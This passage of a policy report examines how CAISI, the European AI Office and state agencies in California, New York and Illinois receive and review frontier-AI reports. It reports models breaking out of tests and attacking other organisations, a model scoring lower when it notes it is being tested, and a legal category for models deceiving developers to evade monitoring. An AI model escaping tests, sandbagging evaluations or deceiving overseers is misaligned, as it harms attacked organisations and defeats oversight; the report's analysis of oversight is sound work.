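Republicans objected too. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), released on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd argued that companies and researchers build on CAISI's findings. He also cited CAISI's public work, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

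CAISI then published an assessment of another Chinese model. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff completed the work on 8 July and released it on 17 July, more than a month after the reported halt, so either the ban had ended or it did not apply to this kind of model.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. In July CAISI and UK AISI also published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and NIST's news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. These are all Chinese models, and in November the Associated Press was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The administration probably exempted Chinese models, either from the start or after complaints like Budd's, and kept the halt for American ones.

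The exemption matters because Americans learn less about the models they use most. In its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models it tested. Staff had to run the same tests on American models to make these comparisons, so they have at least some of the results for a similar report on those models.

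The assessment of Kimi K3 rested on less evidence. CAISI estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and warned that the result was less certain than those for other models. But CAISI wrote the report with Britain's AI Security Institute, which lists it on its own website. To suppress it, the White House would also have had to persuade the British government. Joint work with an ally may therefore give some protection against a halt, although publishing a report on a Chinese model did not test this.

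The halt also took away less than one might think from the headlines, because the public was already learning less about American models before it. The detailed joint reports on new American models, including o1, date from 2024. CAISI's best-known reports before June 2026, such as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* from November 2025, were already about Chinese models.

### A line to the White House

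On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that adopted the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. CAISI became CAISSI. This renaming changed much less than the one in 2025. A copy of the centre's earlier page on Longterm Wiki describes its duties towards other agencies and foreign regulators in the same words as the current page, except with "AI" in place of "SI". The Marine Corps told its staff that the new term covers the same technologies and leaves the rules unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

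A change in who directs the centre would matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In October the administration had also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

Supporters of the new reporting line told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June 2026 support their case. Presidential advisers paid little attention to CAISI's tests when they decided what to do about Anthropic's models, and someone who works for the White House is more likely to be present for such decisions. UK AISI already has this kind of access through the Cabinet Office and Jade Leung's work for the prime minister.

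Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Recent events support the critics' fear, since the White House had already removed one director and stopped some of CAISI's publications. But it did both before the new reporting line existed, so keeping the centre inside NIST had not protected it.

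Britain's example suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders and still publish bad news. UK AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had attacked out-of-scope targets, and in August it described its own failure to monitor its tests. To do the same, CAISI would need a formal reporting line, so that everyone knows who may give it instructions, and the right to finish its findings before any political adviser sees them. An informal line provides neither, and if an adviser asks for a softer sentence over the phone, nobody outside the conversation will know. Closeness to one president may also count against CAISI under the next, who could see it as part of the previous White House.

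On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, another body close to the president. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and three other senior officials are vice-chairs. The article names no members from CAISI. The group has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, a period that runs into 2027.

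Under its reported charter, the Force will consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past safeguards. The duty that Trump revoked in 2025 covered other things, mainly training, security and test results. But if the Force recommends a new duty, the government will have to rebuild a mandatory reporting system that it dropped two years earlier. A later president could abolish the Force by signing an order, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

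### What survived

| | End of 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duty on developers to report | Yes | No |
| Developers with testing agreements | 2 | 5 (May) |
| Tests of unreleased models | Yes | Yes (mid-2026) |
| Head of AI safety | Paul Christiano | Paul Christiano (mid-2026) |
| Permanent director | Elizabeth Kelly | None (November) |
| Detailed public reports on new American models | Yes, including o1 | Apparently none after the June halt |
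| Joint testing with UK AISI | Yes | Yes (July) |

The technical work lasted better than anything that depended on the president's approval. Developers had their own reasons to continue the tests, and OpenAI asked the administration to preserve CAISI's role. Methods are especially easy to keep once staff have written them down, because a new team could use them even if every current employee left. NIST's list of CAISI-related work includes written guidance on the statistics of evaluating language models, as well as an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it.

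The government lost its right to demand information, and the public now sees much less of what the government finds. These losses make each other worse because a developer can decline to take part, and outsiders are less likely to notice that a report is missing.

### A founding statute

A statute would protect the centre's existence, because only Congress can repeal it. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to give the institute a legal basis, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

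The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's present responsibilities into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and order a study on whether it should leave NIST and have more authority. Transformer reports that the House Science Committee considered and amended the bill in the last week of June 2026. Some lawmakers had discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and experience with secret work. They worried that the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with testing for danger.

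The Great American AI Act goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan wrote it as a discussion draft and had not introduced it by mid-2026. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, take it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which most Democrats found too broad. Obernolte and Trahan have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

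Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will expire with the present Congress and have to be reintroduced. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that voters have elected new Democratic majorities. These majorities may be more willing to give CAISI real powers, but Trump could veto such a bill. He is more likely to sign one that only makes CAISI permanent.

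Even if a statute passes, it cannot make a president use the centre. Support from both main parties has protected UK AISI better than a law has protected the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has had a founding statute since 2018 but still lost a third of its staff. UK AISI has no founding statute, yet it has kept growing since Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it in 2023, through Labour's election victory in 2024 and a further change of prime minister.

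A statute is more useful if it gives the centre duties that outsiders can check. Congress could require CAISI to send lawmakers an unclassified summary of its tests every six months, so that stopping the summaries would break the law. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the classified process under Executive Order 14409 has no such requirement and no role for the Government Accountability Office. If officials quietly stopped that process, Congress might not find out.

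### Money, people and paper

Multi-year funding protects an office from a single bad budget. Congress grants CAISI's ordinary budget one year at a time, but a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund helped pay for staff and tools through the change of president and the reorganisation. Multi-year funding is also harder to withhold until it expires, as the Trump administration did with about $4.9 billion in foreign aid in 2025. A president would usually have to withhold three-year funding for much longer, which would give Congress and the courts more time to respond.

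Career leadership would have helped in April 2026. If the director had been a civil servant whom the agency chose through open competition, his former employer would have been a conflict of interest to manage rather than a reason for the White House to remove him. A fixed term may not protect a director from dismissal. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes American job figures, in August 2025 after weak figures, even though the post has a four-year term. In January 2025 he had also signed an order meant to make career officials in policy roles easier to dismiss. The safest arrangement is probably a career deputy who knows every developer's file and stays when the director leaves.

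Written records matter because officials leave even when nobody forces them out. If each official has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, an official who reads Corvane's report today has a 41% chance of still being there in four years (0.8^4). If four officials read it, the chance that at least one remains is 88%. But more readers also mean a higher risk of a leak, so a short note in the file is a better safeguard than a long list of readers. The note should record what the company claimed, what officials checked, what worried them, and what the company promised. It has to stay with the report if the office moves to another department, and its new readers need clearances before the previous readers leave.

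Agreements with developers are the hardest to make durable. An agreement still binds the agency under a new president, but the new administration can direct the agency to renegotiate, as the commerce secretary did before May 2026. A developer can also wait for an administration that asks for less. The agreements could at least require either side to give six months' notice before withdrawing, so that a company could not leave just before a launch. They could also state that the developer owes the same commitments to any office that takes over the work.

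Corvane had to report every six months on the block it had put on dangerous biology. If the agreement had also required the company to copy its original promise onto the first page of each report, the new official would have seen at once that Corvane had broken that promise.

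## The European AI Office: reviewing documentation on systemic-risk models

CAISI's access to models depends on agreements that each new administration can renegotiate. The European AI Office receives its documents under a regulation that only the EU's lawmakers can change, so its access is less vulnerable to elections. The Office's difficulty is having enough staff who can evaluate the documents.

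A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model whose developer has extra duties under the AI Act because of the model's capabilities or reach. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this currently means any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of these models but is vague about how, and the voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Transformer reported that 27 companies had signed the code by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

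### What developers send, and when

Most of these deadlines come from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

| Document | Main contents | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The company is developing a systemic-risk model | Within two weeks of the company knowing this |
| Safety and Security Framework | How the company measures risk, what level it accepts, and when it expects a model to reach the next level | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which must come at least two weeks before release |
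| Model Report | The risks and safeguards of one model, and why the company decided to go ahead | By the day of release |
| Updated Model Report | What has changed and why | Within five business days of approval, and normally every six months for the company's most capable models |
| Serious-incident report | What happened, who suffered harm, and how the model was involved | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
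| Technical documentation | The model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards in detail | Only on request |

Corvane sent its Model Report six weeks before release. The Code would have let it wait until release day, or up to 15 business days longer if it had sent a shorter interim report and the Office believed it was acting in good faith. A Model Report is therefore a poor tool for stopping a release. The Office will usually find a problem after customers already have the model, and will then have to get the company to fix, restrict or withdraw it. The Office can do better by using the earlier notification to start asking questions while the company is still training the model.

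The AI Office receives the Framework and the Model Report without the redactions made to the public versions. A company may leave out of the Model Report only what its own country's national-security laws require it to withhold. If CAISI and the NSA test an American model in a classified setting and find something alarming, the AI Office's copy could therefore lack that finding.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The first report covers the basic facts and the company's response. If the incident continues, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident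 ends and must explain the root cause.

These deadlines are much shorter than the time OpenAI took in Australia. If the Medicare breach had happened in Europe and had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report would have been due by about 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But the Code's deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so OpenAI would not have missed any reporting deadline during the 54 days when the evidence sat unread in its records.

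### Judging a Model Report

A Model Report starts by describing the model's design and training, the versions on sale, and how the company wants it to behave, including the topics it should refuse. The reviewer mainly has to check that the company tested the version it is selling, with the same tools and safeguards.

The company then has to justify going ahead by explaining why it finds the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it allowed, and what would make the justification fail. Corvane's margin is the six points between its score of 44% and its threshold of 50%. If Corvane asked 100 questions once each, the margin of error would be almost ten points either way, so the true score could be above the threshold even if the model performed as well as it could. The reviewer also has to ask whether 50% was a sensible threshold, because companies choose their own. CSET points out that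 they have to choose in advance, which makes it harder to move the threshold just before a release. The Office can catch a late change by comparing the report with the Framework it already holds.

The longest part covers tests and safeguards. Every company must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must report all relevant test results, explain how it scored them, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. It must also describe which attackers its security can keep out and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The US Commerce Department would have collected similar plans under the rule it never finished.

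This part must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In Corvane's test, the model wrote in 40% of runs that it was probably being tested. If the samples include the model's written reasoning, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five comes from such a run (1 − 0.6^5). A reviewer who recognised the problem could then request more samples, which the Code entitles the Office to do. In 100 runs, about 40 would mention a test, and the gap between the 22% score in those runs and the 58% score in the rest would be far too large to be explained by chance. But if the model mentioned a test in only 5% of runs, there would be a more than 75% chance that none of the five samples came from such a run.

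Reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers come next, where they exist and confidentiality allows. The company has to explain why it chose an evaluator, or why it used none. A favourable report is weak evidence if the evaluator had only two days, or saw only the version of the model with every safeguard on, so the AI Office's reviewer has to check how much time and access the evaluator had.

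Finally, the company describes anything about the model that changes the risks more widely, such as a new training method or written reasoning that people find harder to follow. The reviewer has to consider other developers too, because they may soon adopt a method that makes reasoning harder to read. The Office would then have to trust their monitoring less as well.

A company's claim that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model deserves particular suspicion. If the company shows this, it can skip some of the required work, including the six-monthly updates and the published summary, so a reviewer who wrongly accepts the claim will receive less information from then on.

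CSET described signing the Code as bringing a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company that follows it complies with the Act. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Office therefore still has to read the reports critically, even those from signatories. Almost nobody else can do so, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

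### How many people there are to read the reports

Published figures for the AI Office's staff seem to conflict, mostly because they count different groups.

| Date | Number | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 | The whole Office, as planned |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | The whole Office |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | The whole Office |
| June 2026 | More than 40 | The AI Safety unit |
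| July 2026 | 36 | The AI Safety unit |
| July 2026 | 71 | The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit together |
| During 2027 | About 40 more | The same two units, as expected |

The first figure comes from the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, and the second from Transformer. The June figures come from a written answer to a member of the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes her as saying that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives the lower figure for the unit, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the last two.

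Only the two figures for the safety unit really conflict. Virkkunen may have included trainees or experts on loan from national governments, or a few people may have left between June and July. If the unit had 36 people, the compliance unit had 35. The other four units work on subjects such as robotics, health and innovation, so comparing the whole Office's 140 staff with UK AISI's would be misleading. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gave "more than 125" in May 2026, the same figure as the previous autumn, and was probably out of date.

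The Office has repeatedly planned to grow faster than it did. In autumn 2025 it wanted to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but by June 2026 it had only a little over 140. In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that it planned to hire 53 more people to handle extra duties under the amended Act. The 40 posts for 2027 may well be filled late too.

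### Pay, passports and procedure

Transformer's account of the Office's hiring problems dates from autumn 2025, but the main obstacles are built into how the EU employs staff. The advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so they keep more of their salary, but the top of the range was still far below the roughly $193,000 that UK AISI offers. Leading AI companies can pay technical staff more than a million dollars a year. The EU's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to raise an offer to the right evaluation designer.

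Staff must also be EU citizens. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI experts is very small, and that many move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. There is also political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule requires this, but an unwritten preference can still slow an appointment.

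The hiring procedure takes several months, and candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In an extreme case, the Commission announced the appointment of a lead scientific adviser around the start of August 2026, some 20 months after applications closed in December 2024. At least two of the Office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

The Office has still attracted some good people. Its safety unit hired researchers from Oxford and Google, and one from UK AISI, so staff move between the Office and UK AISI in both directions. The Office's legal power may be part of the appeal, since it can order a company to fix a fault that its specialists find.

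### Help from outside

The Scientific Panel has 60 members and also advises national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It first met shortly before enforcement began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among its members. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code's safety chapter, so he knows what the drafters meant where its wording is vague.

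The panel gives the Office access to experts it could probably never hire, but only for a little of their time. If each of the 60 experts gave ten days a year (a hypothetical figure), the total would be 600 days, less than the work of three full-time staff. That would be enough time to advise on which questions to ask or to examine one disputed result in depth, but not to read every Model Report.

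The lead scientific adviser, Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, supports the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps with hacking risks, and Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in 2026. Early that year, the Commission had not decided which EU body should receive such access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a spokesman named ENISA, the AI Office and the directorate-general above it as candidates to receive a model from OpenAI. A company ready to hand over a model in an emergency should not have to wait for that decision.

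Outside evaluators can work for the Commission, under Article 92, or for the developer. Under the Code, developers must find independent evaluators before a release, with some exceptions, and give others free access afterwards. That access must include the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against these later evaluators for publishing their findings, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These rules partly address the worry that testers who embarrass a company will lose their access, although the developer still sets the criteria for choosing testers.

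etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was also building secure environments on its own premises to examine the most advanced models itself, rather than rely only on what developers report. The article gave no completion date.

Since August, the Office has also had a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers. An engineer at Corvane who knew about page 96 could use it to tell the Office where to look, which would save a reviewer days.

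### The first requests for information

Sources disagree about when the Commission sent its first formal requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right for all the requests, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent one. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Virkkunen published that weekend.

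Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed the letters. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that on 1 September he put the number of companies at more than 30 and named two subjects, but it does not quote him on when the letters were sent. The best date is therefore 24 August, given by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers and the only one of these authors to describe the letters themselves.

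In the first set of questions, on safety, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure their models, use outside evaluators, and monitor models once they are on the market. The second set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Mondaq gives the figure of more than 30 companies for the second set alone, whereas Regnier gave it as the total for both.

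In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no training data summaries. They assessed five summaries from other developers and passed four, so small teams can evidently do the work. The summaries matter to copyright holders and privacy regulators, but the safety unit will learn little from them about whether a model is dangerous.

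Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The letters went to model providers, which have to answer, although a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also describes the requests as binding. The title was a poor choice if the Commission wanted every company to understand that it had to answer.

Regnier would not name the recipients or confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. On 9 October she told dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. A month later, she said the August request had gone to all the main AI companies.

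DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that by 9 November, 11 weeks after the letters went out, every company had replied and the Office was still analysing the answers. The delay may reflect careful legal work, late replies or too few staff to read the answers, but the Commission has not published enough to tell which.

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. It asked how many there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

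The Commission had to ask because the incident reports were incomplete. Both companies had told it about some incidents before the public heard of them, according to officials quoted by Euronext on 31 July. But in November Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of others from the press, and that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she added that investigations were a possible next step. This suggests that the "investigation" in some October headlines, such as the one in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), was still only a request for information. By early December, the Commission had apparently announced no finding of infringement, compulsory evaluation or fine.

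The AI Office may also face a legal fight over incidents in which a model escapes from a test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think it does not cover these escapes. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have weaker grounds to object, because they promised to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. But that promise is voluntary, and a court would have to decide the case on the Act.

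### Early enforcement of the Digital Services Act

The Commission has enforced a new technology law from scratch before. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and that December the Commission opened a formal case against X, formerly Twitter. Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024) reported a round of information requests in January 2024. Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information on generative AI and targeted advertising* reported another in March 2024, about how eight services were limiting the risks of generative AI before elections. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law.

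By that standard, the AI Office has not been slow. It sent its first requests 22 days after its powers took effect and questioned more companies than the platform team did in January 2024. It is now about as far into enforcement as the Commission was when it opened the case against X, so the lack of a formal case in early December is little evidence of delay. If the AI Office takes as long to impose its first fine as the Commission did with X, it will do so around the end of 2028.

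The comparison also makes the Office look better placed than it is. Christoph notes that the platform team was larger and had years of experience with competition law. That team also had far more help from the public, because anyone can look for illegal posts on a social network and the largest platforms have to publish their risk assessments and audits. Outsiders can't check a Model Report in this way, so the AI Office has to find most of the faults itself.

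### Whether the Office is too small

Several critics think the Office needs many more people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030, but Christoph cites this figure without the calculation behind it. If all 40 new posts are filled and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027 and will need about 49 more over the next three years to reach 160.

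The opposite view is that the Office does not need to match the developers' staff, because the developers have to run the tests, hire evaluators and write the reports, while the Office only has to find the weak points. Few companies develop systemic-risk models, and the law supports a selective approach, since the Commission can normally use Article 92 only where documents were not enough. CAISI has also carried out dozens of evaluations with a small staff, although it does not have to defend its findings in court.

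The number of people the Office needs depends mainly on how much checking it does itself. If each test takes 84 days of staff time, as for Corvane's model, testing the 16 models in the earlier workload example once a year for all four risks would take 5,376 days. That is the work of about 24 full-time people, or two-thirds of the safety unit. If the number of models doubled, the tests alone would need 49 people. If the Office instead tested only four models, each for the one risk where its report looked weakest, it would need 336 days, or fewer than two people. These figures exclude the time needed to build the tests, which can take months.

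Selective testing seems the better plan for now, but it only works if the Office can use the reports to choose the right tests. In November, civil-society groups and researchers argued in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as how much computing power a company used and how its model scored. The Office's experience supports their argument, because even after receiving incident reports, it did not know how many incidents there had been.

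More staff in Brussels would not have fixed all of that, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. But with more engineers, the Office could examine how developers search their own records and ask why OpenAI took so long to find the Medicare breach. It would also help to test two models a year, chosen at random from those whose reports looked flawless. At the same rate, this would require less than one extra full-time person, and no developer could count on a well-written report to avoid testing.

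How the 40 new posts are divided therefore matters as much as their number. The compliance unit deals with 30 or more companies over copyright and training data, and could easily take most of the new posts. But the Office's hardest job is to notice when a low score like Corvane's might be false, and for that it needs more evaluation designers and people who have trained large models.

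## State agencies that receive reports: California, New York and Illinois

No US federal law has required developers to report on their models since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have partly filled this gap with their own laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company has its offices. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the similar transparency rules in these three large states as an emerging national standard.

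All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's order. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have yearly revenue above $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### California's emergency office

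SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers send their confidential reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
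2. a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident;
3. a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

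Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that authority could be the police rather than Cal OES. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. Cal OES must review each report, but the law gives it no power to demand the underlying logs or test records.

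Large developers also send quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. SB 53 expressly lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but that provision does not cover the summaries. An official who cannot interpret a summary therefore has no clear permission to show it to CAISI.

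The public cannot obtain either kind of document through a records request. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so lawmakers may not learn from it whether anyone has opened them.

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's reporting duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation, far less than the European Commission's maximum fines. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but it sets no penalty if they don't.

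Cal OES takes the reports through a secure portal on the page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which suggests that cybersecurity staff see them first. Those staff would be well placed to judge a report of stolen weights, but probably not one about biology. The page does not identify who reads the reports, describe their training or give the number of reports. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists a proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for all of Cal OES in 2026–27, but most of the money is for grants and special programmes.

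Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that California's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, asked for $4.3 million for new legal duties, including those under that law. The department expected to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants, less than IFP's estimate of the cost of one full-time technical employee.

California may not need many people to review developers' summaries. If eight large developers each sent four summaries a year, and each summary took 30 hours to review, the work would take 960 hours a year. One specialist with 1,000 hours a year for reading could just manage that. The first official figures on incidents are not due until January 2027, and they could well be zero because few events would meet the definition of an incident.

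The definition was too narrow for the best-known incidents of 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the OpenAI hack fell outside SB 53 and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards".

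Governor Gavin Newsom responded on 18 September by giving Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", accept outside evaluators and have an independent party verify their safety frameworks. His office announced the next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

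Even under a broader definition, Cal OES would not have received Corvane's page 96. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but it does not require the developer to send the state the full report. An employee who worked on these risks could tell the attorney general about the table, and the law would protect her from retaliation if she had reasonable cause to believe that the table revealed a specific and substantial danger.

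### New York's financial regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her condition that the state create a new office to receive the reports. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

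The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to report incidents to the office within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Banks already have 72 hours to report cyberattacks to the department. Large developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, unless the office agrees to another schedule.

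New York's office has two advantages over Cal OES. It can share the summaries with other government bodies, so a state official could ask CAISI for help. It can also make rules that require more information, such as details after an incident or copies of a developer's safety framework. New York could use such a rule to ask for the evidence that SB 53 lets a developer leave out.

Large developers pay for the office in proportional shares. The law does not set a number of staff or require technical expertise, but the levy makes that expertise easier to afford. Ten technical employees would cost $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate, or about $440,000 for each of eight developers if they paid equally. Because the levy is compulsory, a company cannot withdraw it when it dislikes a finding, as it could withdraw the free model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain. The office will still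 have to compete with the laboratories for staff.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, offices and main owners, and three people who can answer the state's questions. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if something important changes. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and can impose a fine of $1,000 a day on a company that has not. WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) gives November 2026 as the start of registration. That date is not in the statute, whose duties apply from 1 January 2027, so it is probably meant to give companies time to prepare.

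The amendment also appears to cite the wrong section by mistake. It exempts internal-use reports from public records requests if developers file them under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers intended, but a cautious company might write less in its summaries until the legislature corrects the reference.

### Illinois's outside auditors

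Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in July, and most of the reporting duties begin in January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and large developers pay for the agency's work.

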